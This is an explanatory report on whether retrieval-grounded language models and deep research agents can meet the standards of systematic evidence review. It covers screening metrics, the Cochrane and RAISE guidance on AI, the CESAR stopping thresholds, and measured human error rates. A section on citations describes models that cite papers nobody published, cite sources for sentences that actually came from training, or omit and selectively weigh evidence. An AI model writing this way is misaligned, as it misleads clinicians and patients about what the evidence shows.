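# Can retrieval-grounded language models meet the standards of systematic evidence review?

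## What systematic reviews and retrieval-grounded models do

A systematic review follows a protocol fixed in advance to find, select, appraise and combine all eligible studies on a question. Health authorities use these reviews when they license drugs, write treatment guidelines and decide what insurance should cover. The largest producer is Cochrane, a not-for-profit network founded in 1993 that includes researchers, clinicians and patients and publishes a detailed handbook on the method. A full review is often published more than two years after its protocol, according to the handbook's opening chapter, *Introduction* (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024).

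Retrieval-grounded language models take minutes to produce text that looks like a systematic review. A language model generates text by predicting it piece by piece, using patterns from its training data and the preceding text. A retrieval-grounded model bases its answers on documents found by search or supplied by the user, and normally cites them. A doctor who asks one whether a drug prevents relapse receives several paragraphs, a conclusion and a list of trials. How far to trust the answer depends on things the text does not show, such as which studies the model left out and whether the cited trials support the claims.

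Systematic reviews and retrieval-grounded models select evidence differently. Deep research services mostly retrieve documents by topical relevance or text quality, according to *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a set of 422 published reviews for testing AI systems. A systematic review defines beforehand what kind of study can answer the question, so it may exclude a paper on exactly the right topic.

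### The stages of a systematic review

One of the reviews in MetaSyn asks whether continuing antidepressant treatment after remission prevents relapse in people with major depression. Reviewers begin with a protocol, a written plan that they publish before the review. They usually break the question into four parts known as PICO: the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. Here the protocol might include only randomized trials in adults whose depression has remitted, with continued medication in one group, placebo in the other, and relapse within a stated period as the outcome. It also specifies how the reviewers will search, judge the studies and combine the results. In *Defining the criteria for including studies*, McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024) list setting criteria in advance among the features that distinguish a systematic review from a narrative one. In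 *Starting a review*, Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) warn that reviewers often know some of the evidence already, and that this knowledge can shape the question, the criteria and the choice of outcomes.

Reviewers next write a search query for each bibliographic database, typically with one group of terms for the condition, one for the treatment and one for the study design. They join the terms within a group with OR and the groups with AND. They add the database's own subject headings, search trial registers and check the reference lists of the studies they find. *Search strategy development* (Arber, Wood and Miller, 2024) describes the aim as a search that is as extensive as possible. An extensive search finds more of the relevant studies and reduces the risk of bias. A trial's results can affect whether and where it is published, so a narrow search can return an unrepresentative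 set of studies. Cochrane's *Searching for studies* (2022) gives this risk as a reason to search more than one database.

A broad search returns thousands of records, most of them irrelevant. Reviewers screen these for eligibility, first by title and abstract, then by full text. In the antidepressant example, a trial of the right drug in the right disease may still be ineligible because its participants were acutely ill or because it compared two drugs with each other. Two people normally make the full-text decisions independently, because one person's mistake or preconception could otherwise exclude an eligible study without anyone noticing. Reviewers also link articles that describe the same trial so that they count it only once. They keep eligible trials even when the results are too poorly reported to include in a calculation, because selective reporting is a source of bias.

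Data extraction means recording specified facts and results from each included study on a standard form. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024), in *Collecting data*, list five elements that together define an outcome: the domain (such as anxiety), the measurement tool, the metric for each participant (such as a final score or a change from baseline), the method of aggregating participants, and the time of measurement. One trial report can contain several results for anxiety, so reviewers have to choose which to extract, and the review's result may depend on their choice. Peer reviewers and readers rarely detect extraction errors, so two people need to extract the data independently to catch errors before the analysis.

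The reviewers then rate the risk of bias, a structured judgment of how far a study's design or conduct could have distorted its result. Without this rating, they would give a flawed trial as much weight as a sound one. For randomized trials, Cochrane's current tool, RoB 2, covers five sources of bias: the randomization process, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. The rating applies to a particular result rather than the whole trial, because a trial may measure deaths reliably but pain badly.

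In the synthesis stage, when the studies are similar enough, reviewers usually combine their results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of the individual studies' effects. In the common inverse-variance method, each study's weight is w = 1/SE², where SE is the standard error of its result. The combined effect is the sum of the weighted effects divided by the sum of the weights. A trial with a standard error of 0.1 therefore gets four times the weight of one with a standard error of 0.2. Reviewers also examine heterogeneity, the variation between studies beyond what chance would produce, because an average of trials with opposing effects may describe none of them. A planned calculation keeps the conclusion from depending on whichever trials seem most persuasive, or on a count of how many reached statistical significance.

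The last step in a systematic review is to rate the certainty of the evidence. Most reviewers use GRADE, which considers risk of bias, consistency between studies, imprecision, indirectness (whether the studies address the question) and publication bias. They rate each outcome separately. Five small trials can produce the same average effect as one large, careful trial, and the rating is meant to stop reviewers from stating both conclusions with equal confidence.

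The sequence alone is a demanding benchmark for a machine, because each stage uses only the output of the previous one. The section "The standards a tool would have to meet" covers the fixed rules about who does what at each stage.

### How a retrieval-grounded model arrives at an answer

A retrieval-grounded system may send the user's question to a search engine unchanged, or a language model may first rewrite it as one or more queries. Either way, the wording determines which documents can be retrieved. Systematic reviewers use long, explicit database queries that others can rerun, whereas a model's queries may change from one run to the next and may never appear in the answer.

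The search engine then ranks documents, or passages cut from them, by how well they match the query. Some engines count shared words. Others convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measure how close the lists are, so that "recurrence of depression" can match "relapse". Both methods score only resemblance, so the system needs a separate step to check whether a trial had a placebo group or followed its patients for six months.

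The system selects passages from the ranking and places them in the model's context, the text that the model can draw on while it writes. A simple system takes the top K passages, where K is a number its designers chose. This cut-off limits how much of the eligible evidence a review can use. If 100 articles are eligible and the system gives the model only 20, the model can use at most a fifth of them, even when the ranking is perfect. The selected passages may also come from an abstract, in which case the model never receives the details of randomization or dropout.

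The model writes its answer from this context, usually with an instruction to rely only on the documents provided. The instruction does not remove what the model learned in training, so a statement in the answer may come from a retrieved passage, from training, or from both, and readers cannot tell which from the prose.

Systems need a separate mechanism for citation because retrieval alone does not link sentences to sources, as Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers. They found four arrangements among systems that use outside documents. In 58%, the system retrieved sources before writing and the model cited from them. In 18%, the model wrote first and the system then looked for sources to match its statements. In 4%, the system retrieved sources during writing, when the model judged that it needed more evidence. In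 the other 20%, the user supplied the documents. The survey's search dates from February 2025, so these shares describe research designs up to then, not products now on sale.

In the same survey, citations pointed to a whole document in 43% of the papers, to a paragraph in 40%, and to a single sentence in only 12%. For a reader checking a relapse rate, a link to the sentence or table that reports the rate is much more useful than a link to a 15-page trial report.

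### Four kinds of tool

Products that share this basic process do quite different parts of a reviewer's work. The simplest are assistants that work only with uploaded documents. The user has already searched for and screened the papers, and the assistant answers questions about them. It can misread a trial or leave out a finding, but the absence of a trial that nobody uploaded is not its error. A high score is evidence that the assistant reads papers and extracts findings well, but it does not measure search.

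Scholarly question-answering systems search a collection of research papers and write a cited answer. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) built one such system, OpenScholar, to synthesize scientific literature. What these systems can find depends on their collection as well as their ranking. A collection that holds only abstracts, or only open-access papers, limits how complete an answer can be, and a better language model cannot remove that limit.

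A deep research agent plans and runs many searches before it writes a cited report. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of such agents, notes that they can form new queries as earlier results come in, which is closer to how a person explores a subject. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a system in which an orchestrator breaks the question into tasks, each with a search query and a description of what to look for. Reader agents extract information from the documents, an aggregator condenses their findings into a short report on each task, and the system combines these reports into the final answer. This division of labor lets an agent cover far more material than would fit in one context window. But it also means that the system summarizes a trial's findings twice before citing them, and a qualification lost in the first summary is hard to recover in the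 second.

In review platforms with model-run stages, the review team remains responsible for the protocol and all other stages. Covidence, EPPI-Reviewer and DistillerSR, which Li and colleagues name among the data systems available to reviewers, began as software for managing human work. Reviewers use them to build forms, enter data independently and compare their entries. When a model screens records or fills in a form inside such a platform, it takes over a defined task and records a decision for each item, which people can inspect or overrule.

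These kinds of tools can overlap, since a vendor can add web search to a document assistant or report generation to a review platform. Still, a result from one kind of tool rarely transfers to another. A model that screens well when it is given each record along with the eligibility criteria may perform poorly when it has to find the records itself.

### Measures of screening

Researchers score a tool against a reference standard, the set of answers treated as true. For screening, this is often the list of studies that a published review included. Each record then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the tool kept it and whether the reference standard lists it as eligible.

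Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of eligible studies that the tool keeps. Specificity is the share of ineligible studies that it correctly rejects. Precision is the share of the records it selected that are eligible. Specificity and precision are easy to confuse, but they have different denominators, and the difference is large in a review.

Suppose a search returns 5,000 records, of which 100 are eligible, and a tool screens them with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

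| | Eligible | Ineligible | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool keeps | 95 | 245 | 340 |
| Tool rejects | 5 | 4,655 | 4,660 |
| Total | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

The tool finds 95 of the 100 eligible records, but it also keeps 245 of the 4,900 ineligible ones (5%). Its precision is 95/340, or 28%, so nearly three in four of the records it keeps are ineligible. That may be acceptable, because reviewers would read 340 full texts instead of 5,000 abstracts, and they would remove the ineligible records at the full-text stage. The 5 missed eligible records would stay excluded, because nobody looks at them again.

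Precision also depends on how rare eligible studies are. If 20 of the 5,000 records were eligible and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the tool would find 19 of them and wrongly flag 249 others, so precision would drop to 7%. A tool's precision can therefore differ greatly between two tests even if its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

Researchers often want a single number. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity and treats the two as equally important. F2 gives more weight to sensitivity:

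F2 = 5 × precision × sensitivity / (4 × precision + sensitivity)

The tool in the table has an F2 of about 0.64 and an F1 of 0.43. F2 gives more weight to sensitivity, which suits screening because missing a study usually does more harm than reading an extra paper. But F2 still combines sensitivity and precision into one number, so readers need to see the sensitivity as well.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the least informative measure here. The tool in the table is right on 4,750 of 5,000 records, or 95%. A tool that rejected every record would be right on 4,900, or 98%, but would find no studies. Xie and colleagues still report accuracy for screening, calculated over the candidates that each system retrieved, alongside sensitivity, precision and F1.

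Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share two raters would reach by chance, given how often each says yes, then kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The tool in the table agrees with the reference standard on 95% of records, but they would agree on about 91.5% by chance because both reject nearly everything, so kappa is only 0.41. For the tool that rejects everything, kappa is 0, which shows, as accuracy did not, that the tool does no better than chance. Kappa can also measure agreement between two human reviewers when neither is treated as correct, and Li and colleagues mention using it for data extractors before they settle their differences.

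Errors in the reference standard distort these measures. If the original reviewers overlooked an eligible trial and the tool finds it, the trial counts as a false alarm. A screening score also covers only the records that the search retrieved. If a search finds 90% of the eligible studies and screening keeps 95% of those, the review includes 85.5% of the eligible studies. Xie and colleagues therefore score retrieval separately, by the share of reference articles in the top K results, and then check the final report, so they can tell whether each missing article was lost in the search or at a later step.

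### Citations, omission and selective synthesis

A citation in a machine-written report raises three separate questions, the first of which is whether the source exists. A model that writes from memory can cite a paper that nobody published, with plausible authors and a journal. Looking up the title normally shows whether the paper is real, and a system that copies references from retrieved records is much less likely to make this error.

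Citation correctness means that the source supports the claim, and checking it requires reading the source. For example, a report might state that continued treatment halves the risk of relapse and cite a real trial that found a reduction of a fifth. The trial is on the right topic, but the statement is still wrong. Partial support is harder to judge, and assessors can reasonably disagree about it, for instance when a report cites a trial in older patients for a claim about adults in general.

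Citation faithfulness means that the model drew a statement from the source it cites. A system that writes first and looks for references afterward may cite a trial that fully supports a sentence, although the sentence came from training. Comparing the sentence with the trial cannot reveal this. This matters because the model might have written the same sentence if the trial had found the opposite, and a reader who assumes the statement is based on the cited trial would be mistaken.

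A report can pass all three questions and still mislead by omission, which means leaving out eligible studies or relevant findings that the system retrieved or could have retrieved. A trial missing from the system's collection is a gap in coverage rather than an omission. Reporting a drug's benefits without the side effects described in the same papers is also an omission. Cochrane (2023), in its *Methodological Expectations of Cochrane Intervention Reviews*, has review authors address adverse effects "to avoid one-sided summaries of the evidence".

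Selective synthesis is drawing a conclusion that gives some of the available evidence undue weight or ignores the rest. For example, if three of ten trials of similar size and quality show a clear benefit and seven show almost none, a report can cite all ten and still base its conclusion that the treatment works on only the three. Human reviewers can make the same mistake, and Cochrane tries to limit it by having them choose the main outcomes before they see the results and avoid undue emphasis on particular subgroups. A retrieval-grounded model normally works without such a plan. Checking its citations one at a time will not reveal the problem, because each may be real, correct and faithful. An assessor has to know what the other seven trials found.

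## The standards a tool would have to meet

Four sets of rules cover most systematic reviews in health. The Cochrane Handbook and its accompanying conduct standards govern how reviewers work. PRISMA 2020 lists 27 items that a published review should report. AMSTAR 2 is a 16-item instrument for judging the quality of a finished review, and GRADE is the method for rating the certainty of the evidence. All four were written for human reviewers, so applying them to a language model takes some interpretation.

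### Rules for the review itself

Under PRISMA, review authors present "the full search strategies for all databases, registers and websites", including any filters and limits. Cochrane authors must also rerun their searches within the 12 months before publication, so they need to keep their queries. A deep research agent could meet the PRISMA rule by logging every query, source and date, but it may generate different queries on a rerun.

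Cochrane's conduct standards call for "(at least) two people working independently" to decide whether each study is eligible. This is mandatory for the final decision but only desirable for the first pass through titles and abstracts. Having two people extract the data is mandatory for outcomes and highly desirable for study characteristics, such as the setting. Two runs of the same model would be a poor substitute, because a model that misreads an eligibility criterion once will probably misread it again. Pairing a model with a person comes closer to the purpose of the rule, but the rule still specifies two people.

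Reviewers also have to account for the studies they left out. In the PRISMA flow diagram, they give the number of records at each stage and the number of full-text reports they excluded for each reason. They cite the excluded studies that a reader might have expected to find and explain why they excluded them. They also cite every included study and describe its characteristics. A retrieval-grounded model normally lists only the papers it used. If a well-known trial is missing from the list, the reader cannot tell whether the system rejected it or never found it.

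Seven of the items in AMSTAR 2 are critical, including a protocol written in advance, an adequate search and a justification for each excluded study. One critical flaw limits a review to a "low" confidence rating, and two or more reduce the rating to "critically low". A machine-written report with no protocol and no list of exclusions would therefore get the lowest rating even if every sentence in it were true.

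GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating for the problems described earlier. Cochrane authors must justify every such change. A model that labels the evidence "moderate" would also have to show readers which problem lowered the rating and for which outcome.

The American rules are similar. *Assessing Quality, Transparency, and Reporting of Individual Studies* (Moher, 2026) summarizes the US National Academies' 2011 standards as requiring methods fixed in advance, public protocols, a comprehensive search and a reproducible process. A committee is now updating the standards, according to the National Academies' *Finding What Works in Health Care*.

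### What the guidance on AI adds

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish evidence reviews, issued a joint position statement on AI (Flemyng, Noel-Storr et al., 2025). It allows review authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigor or integrity of the review. Review authors remain accountable for the content, the methods and the decision to use AI. They should make that decision while writing the protocol, taking into account who will use the review and how much error those users can tolerate.

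Authors must disclose any AI that makes or suggests a judgment. This requirement covers eligibility decisions, data extraction, risk-of-bias and GRADE ratings, and text that summarizes the strength of the evidence, but generally not help with spelling or grammar. They give the tool's name, version and date of use, the review stages it affected, the evidence that it is sound, its limitations and any interest they have in it. Where practical, they also publish the prompts and outputs.

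PRISMA 2020 already has items for automation tools, and its developers are partly updating it to cover AI, as Cochrane (2026) reports. Holst and colleagues (2025) proposed a separate checklist for AI use, PRISMA-trAIce. The checklist has no official standing, and several of PRISMA's developers responded to it in *PRISMA-trAIce*, subtitled "A Name Without Endorsement" (Moher, Page and colleagues, 2026).

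The joint statement is based on a longer set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). The University of British Columbia's wiki dates the first version to September 2024, the second to June 2025 and the third to March 13, 2026. *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide from the software vendor Nested Knowledge, refers to an April 2026 framework. This is probably the March version, since Cochrane also dates the release to March. The RAISE team continues to revise the guidance.

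The third RAISE paper sorts uses of AI into five classes, from acceptable to not acceptable. Two of the middle classes, human verification and validation within the review, are easy to confuse. Human verification means that a person reads the whole output and corrects it. Validation within the review means that the team first tests the tool on the team's own material and may then rely on the output if performance is adequate. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, put question formulation, drafting and the translation of search queries under verification, and screening, data extraction and quality assessment under validation.

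The limits are tighter for deep research agents. RAISE rates search agents such as Elicit and Undermind as acceptable for exploring a literature, but the accompanying advice, which Cochrane reproduces, is that they should not be part of any formal evidence retrieval. According to a summary by the vendor Nested Knowledge, which the vendor warns is unofficial, RAISE also classes language models as not acceptable for quantitative synthesis across studies. Thomas and Hair make a related point in a slide headed "Summarisation is not synthesis". An agent that searches, selects studies and draws conclusions on its own would therefore fall outside the current guidance, however well it scored on citations.

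### What developers must provide

Review authors can justify using a tool only if its developer has published enough about it. The joint statement calls on developers to explain publicly how the system works and its terms of use, to publish full evaluations, and to describe its strengths, limitations and possible biases. It also advises authors to look for evaluations by independent methodologists. A tool tested only on English-language, open-access papers may be unsuitable for a review that depends on other sources.

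*What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) lists reasons to reject a tool, including performance claims that rest solely on the developer's own studies, validation that nobody can replicate, and terms that let the vendor train models on uploaded content with no way to opt out. Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, says the current recommendation for all tools based on large language models is "proceed with mitigations", meaning human verification or validation within the review.

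Cochrane has applied such criteria in choosing products for a study of AI tools. It received 48 submissions in late 2025 and shortlisted nine. Cochrane reports that its advisers removed two because they lacked publicly available evaluations. The advisers ranked the other seven and chose the top two, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, leaving five in reserve. Cochrane states that the selection is not an endorsement, and authors who want to use either product still have to justify using it.

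### Whether anyone has set an accuracy threshold

No general numerical threshold has emerged. Cochrane (2025) listed "exploring acceptable AI accuracy standards" among its projects, and in June 2026 Flemyng wrote that there was still no agreement on what is good enough. The closest older rule is in AMSTAR 2, which allows one human reviewer to select studies alone if two reviewers first reached at least 80% agreement on a sample. That would be a weak test for a screening tool, because chance agreement alone can exceed 80% when few records are eligible.

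Cochrane has, however, set numbers for its own study, CESAR (Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review methods). *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) explains that the design comes from adaptive platform trials in medicine, which compare several treatments with one shared control group and can drop or add treatments along the way. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* (Gartlehner) describes a plan for 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Teams complete screening and extraction in three ways: conventionally, with AI assistance, and fully automatically. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) published the protocol in a journal as *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*.

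The team stops using a tool if it crosses either boundary for a measure. These are the figures that Flemyng published in June 2026:

| Measure | Stop if the estimate is | Stop if the upper 95% confidence limit is |
|---|---:|---:|
| Screening sensitivity | below 80% | below 95% |
| Full-text screening specificity | below 50% | below 60% |
| Extraction sensitivity | below 92% | below 97% |
| Major extraction errors | above 3% | above 2% |

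These are rules for dropping a tool, and staying within them is weak evidence that the tool is good. A screening tool can stay in the study without anyone having shown that its sensitivity reaches 95%. Suppose a tool finds 18 of 20 eligible studies. Its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97% (by the Wilson method). That interval includes 95%, so the tool stays. A tool that finds 180 of 200 has the same sensitivity, but its interval is about 85% to 93%, so it is dropped. The first tool stays only because there is less evidence about it.

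The numbers also rest on limited evidence. The screening boundaries come from *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025), a survey of 92 people with an interest in the field about how accurate they expected AI to be. According to Gartlehner, the lower boundary is the 25th percentile of expectations and the higher one is the 75th. Flemyng noted that some respondents were confused about what precision and recall meant. The extraction figures were still changing in 2026, with sensitivity at 90% and 98% in Gartlehner's April slides and 92% and 97% in the June table.

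CESAR may eventually provide a better basis, because the team also plans to measure how errors affect meta-analyses and certainty ratings. But its analysis will be exploratory and descriptive, and the reviews are a convenience sample. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his listed affiliations, has held an equity stake in Nested Knowledge since 2024.

### Human performance or a fixed minimum

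One possible standard is that a tool do no worse than trained people. Cochrane noted in 2025 that human reviewers are rarely 100% accurate, and the joint statement estimates a 13% risk that a single reviewer will wrongly exclude a relevant study at the abstract stage. Requiring a tool to find at least 95% of eligible studies could therefore rule out one that finds 92% and leave the work to a person who finds 87%. Comparing tools with people also accounts for how hard the abstracts are to screen, since vague ones are harder for both people and models.

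How hard it is to match human performance depends on which humans the tool is compared with. Two experienced reviewers who settle their disagreements are harder to match than one tired reviewer, and a developer can choose the easier comparison. If the reference standard consists of the human reviewers' own decisions, those reviewers score 100% by construction and the tool can at best tie. Even with the same error rate, a tool may do more harm than human reviewers, because separate human teams make partly different mistakes, while a widely used model could miss the same kind of trial in hundreds of reviews.

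A fixed minimum sensitivity is simpler. A review team can write it into the protocol and test every tool against it without a human comparison group, and weak human performance cannot lower it. However, sensitivity counts every missed study equally. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023) raises this objection and proposes judging tools partly by how their omissions affect the results of the meta-analysis.

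Two tools with the same sensitivity can produce different combined effects, depending on which trials they miss. For example, a review might include nine small trials, each with an effect of −0.4 and a standard error of 0.3, and one large trial with an effect of −0.1 and a standard error of 0.1. With inverse-variance weights, the large trial has half the total weight and the combined effect is −0.25. A tool that misses one of the ten trials has a sensitivity of 90%, but the combined effect becomes −0.24 if the missed trial is small and −0.40 if it is the large one.

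The two standards work better together. A tool should at least match the human process it would replace, and it should also meet a minimum standard to protect readers where that process is poor. Even if a tool meets both, someone still needs to check whether the studies it missed would have changed the conclusion.

### When a hosted model changes

Most people use language models that run on a provider's servers. The provider can change the model without giving notice or renaming the product, so a team that repeats its screening six months later may be using a different system. The search index or ranking method can also change. Even if nothing changes, a model may give different answers to the same prompt because the software often chooses words partly at random.

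Changes in model version weaken validation as well as replication. A test run in March is evidence about the version available then, and a living review, which its authors update as new studies appear, may outlast several versions. Flemyng and Lenkewitz's checklist for choosing a tool, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, therefore covers whether the user has a record of the model version and prompts, and whether performance can change over time.

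CESAR covers part of the problem. The team runs each fully automated task 10 times within a single day and compares the recall, which measures random variation but cannot detect an update the following month. To detect updates, a team would need to keep a fixed set of records with known answers and retest the tool on it before each use. Saving every decision with its reason would also let an auditor check what the model decided, even if the provider withdraws the old version and nobody can repeat the run.

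### The rules as tests

| Requirement | Basis | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible search | PRISMA 2020, Cochrane | Another team reruns the logged queries and retrieves the same records, apart from new ones |
| Complete selection | Cochrane, AMSTAR 2 | Sensitivity of search and of screening, each with a confidence interval, plus the effect of missed studies on the result |
| Duplicate, independent decisions | Cochrane, AMSTAR 2 | Comparison with people who have not seen the tool's output, with major errors counted separately |
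| Reasons for full-text exclusions | PRISMA 2020, AMSTAR 2 | Every excluded report has a reason that a reviewer can check against the protocol |
| Full list of included studies | PRISMA 2020 | The list matches the studies that the synthesis actually uses |
| Justified certainty ratings | GRADE, Cochrane | Trained raters compare both the level and the reasons for each outcome |
| Disclosure and validation | Joint statement, RAISE | The report gives the version, date, prompts and evidence of performance on similar material |
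| Stable output | RAISE, CESAR | Repeated runs on one version, and a new run on fixed records after any update |

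## How often human reviewers and authors get it wrong

Systematic reviewers work in pairs because one person alone makes too many mistakes. Researchers have measured those mistakes at most stages of a review, usually by repeating published work or by giving several people the same task. The error rates they found range from near zero to 85%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted, which might be a single decision, a trial, or a whole review with at least one error, though reviewers also differ in skill.

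### Searching and screening

Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, repeated several stages of 10 reviews of health treatments from November 2020. Two information specialists, each with more than 25 years of experience, reran the database searches as the original teams had reported them, without knowing how many records to expect. In the 43 searches that could be compared with the original counts, one specialist's count differed from the original by more than 10% in 25 (58%), and the other's in 21 (49%). The two specialists' counts differed from each other by more than 10% in 14 of 45 searches. They attributed the mismatches with the original counts mainly to syntax errors, undisclosed limits and differences between database platforms.

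A different record count does not prove that anyone missed an eligible study, since the extra or missing records may all be irrelevant. Still, about half of these human searches would fail a strict test of reproducibility, even though they came from unusually well-reported reviews. Hamilton and colleagues could use only 10 of the 300 reviews they started with, partly because they required a full search strategy for every database.

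The largest set of human screening decisions comes from *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020), which covers 25 reviews that one US evidence center completed between 2010 and 2017. Two people screened each abstract, for a total of 278,934 decisions on 139,467 records. Wang and colleagues called a decision wrong if it disagreed with the final list of included studies, and 10.76% were wrong (95% confidence interval 7.43% to 14.09%). The rate varied from 5.76% in hematology to 21.11% in primary care, although each of those figures comes from only two or three reviews.

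The 10.76% error rate combines wrong exclusions with wrong inclusions, so it is not the share of eligible studies that a reviewer misses. The published numbers imply that most of the errors were wrong inclusions. The final reviews included 5.48% of the records. At least one of the two screeners kept each of those studies, so at most half of the decisions on them were wrong exclusions. Wrong exclusions therefore make up no more than about 2.7% of all decisions. The remaining errors, at least 8 percentage points, were decisions to keep abstracts that the team rejected after reading the full text. Careful screeners deliberately keep a study when its abstract is vague.

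Wang and colleagues also could not count the worst mistake, in which both screeners rejected an eligible study, because that study never reached the final list. They conclude that a tool with error rates similar to those of humans is likely adequate. One affiliation on the paper is Evidence Partners, the company that makes DistillerSR, the software the reviewers used.

*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial that gives a more direct estimate of missed studies. The researchers recruited 280 people through Cochrane Crowd, an online platform where volunteers help to screen records. After a training exercise, each person screened 100 abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic. The reference standard came from two published reviews. The participants made 24,942 decisions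 on 2,000 abstracts, about 12 for each abstract, so the researchers could calculate how well one person or a pair would have done.

| Screening by | Sensitivity (95% CI) | Specificity (95% CI) |
|---|---:|---:|
| One person | 86.6% (80.6–91.2) | 79.2% (77.4–80.9) |
| Two people | 97.5% (95.1–98.8) | 68.7% (66.4–71.0) |

If two people's misses were unrelated, a pair would miss 13.4% of 13.4% of the eligible studies, or 1.8%. The observed figure, 2.5%, is close, so when one person wrongly rejected an abstract, the other usually kept it. Adding a second person takes more time, however. In the earlier example of 5,000 records with 100 eligible studies, one person would miss about 13 studies at these rates and send 1,020 ineligible records to full-text screening. A pair would miss two or three and send about 1,530.

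The 13% risk in the joint position statement on AI matches the result of this trial, which covered two topics and involved people who had done one training exercise. Experienced reviewers may do better. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt and colleagues, 2019) excludes evaluations of students and people without screening experience, which left four evaluations with nine reviewers and 23 rounds of single screening. The median share of missed studies was 5%, but the range was 0% to 58%. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* summarizes three other studies, in which individual reviewers had sensitivities between 47% and 90%, while pairs missed at most about 1% of the studies that full-text screening later confirmed.

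The difficulty of the topic and the quality of the training probably explain some of this variation. For *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a review that its team updates as new trials appear, Cochrane Crowd volunteers screened 10,198 records and found 109 of the 123 eligible studies (89%). The review team blamed the result on harder eligibility criteria than usual and a training module with only five practice records.

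Few researchers have checked whether the missed studies would have changed a review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* describes two earlier attempts, both from 2016. Shemilt and colleagues found no change, but Pham and colleagues found substantial changes in three of six screenings by a single person.

Reviewers agree more at the full-text stage, where they have more information. Two members of Hamilton's team, who did not know the original decisions, screened 185 full-text articles from the 10 reviews. Their joint decisions differed from the original ones on 13 articles, for a kappa of 0.82. The team attributed only three of these differences to mistakes by the two screeners. In four cases the original reviewers had described their eligibility criteria incompletely or ambiguously, and in another four the study's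 coordinator had passed on incomplete or incorrect criteria. The team could not explain the remaining two.

### Extracting the data

Extraction errors are more common than screening errors, and their measured frequency depends heavily on whether one counts trials, meta-analyses or reviews. In *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) checked the data in 201 reviews of treatment harms against trial reports, registry entries and company websites. They could not reproduce the reviewers' numbers for 1,762 of 10,386 trials (17.0%). Because a meta-analysis combined about 12 trials on average, the same errors affected 66.8% of the meta-analyses and 85.1% of the reviews.

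Almost half of these errors were wrong numbers. In one review of heart failure, the reviewers recorded 482 cases in a trial that had reported 68; they had copied the number of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects. Other reviewers swapped the treatment and control groups, or entered zero when a trial had not reported the outcome. Another 30% of the errors were ambiguous, meaning that Xu and colleagues could not find the number anywhere and did not know whether it was right. Without those cases, the error rate per trial would be 11.9%.

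*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) reviews six older studies. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which postgraduate students in China extracted data from 20 randomized trials. Definitions of an error vary too much for the rates below to be comparable.

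| Researchers | What counted as an error | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Numbers that do not match the original sources | 17.0% of trials |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues, 2007 | An effect off by more than 0.1 standard deviations | 63% of meta-analyses, with two trials checked in each |
| Jones and colleagues, 2005 | Any data-handling error that a statistician found | Half or more of Cochrane reviews |
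| Carroll and colleagues, 2013 | Any difference from the researchers' own review | 8% to 42%, depending on the outcome and review |
| Horton and colleagues, 2010 | Any difference from a double-checked extraction | About a quarter of items |
| Zhu and colleagues | At least one of four numbers wrong | 60% to 65% of trials |

Summaries of the Jones study are themselves inconsistent. Mathes and colleagues give its sample as 42 reviews in their text but 34 in their table, and say that half contained errors. Xu and colleagues report errors in 20 of 34, or 59%.

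The students in Zhu's trial look far less accurate than everyone else, partly because Zhu and colleagues counted errors per extracted trial. For each one, the students recorded the number of events and the number of patients in two groups, and the whole trial counted as wrong if any of those four numbers was wrong. If mistakes in the four numbers were unrelated, an error in 65% of trials would correspond to an error in about 23% of the numbers. The students were also reading in English, which was not their native language. Zhu and colleagues chose postgraduates because they do most of the extraction in published reviews.

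The benefit of a second person is less clear for extraction than for screening. After pairs of students compared their forms and settled their differences, the share of trials with an error fell by about 20 percentage points, to between 40% and 45%. Two earlier randomized trials described by Zhu and colleagues found smaller benefits, but both compared two ways of using a second person, so they do not show how one person would do unchecked. In one, by Buscemi and colleagues, the error rate was 14.5% with two independent extractors and 17.7% with one extractor and a checker. In the other, from 2018, the rates were 15% and 16%. Of the 201 reviews that Xu and colleagues examined, 167 stated that two people had extracted the data, but this evidently did not prevent the errors.

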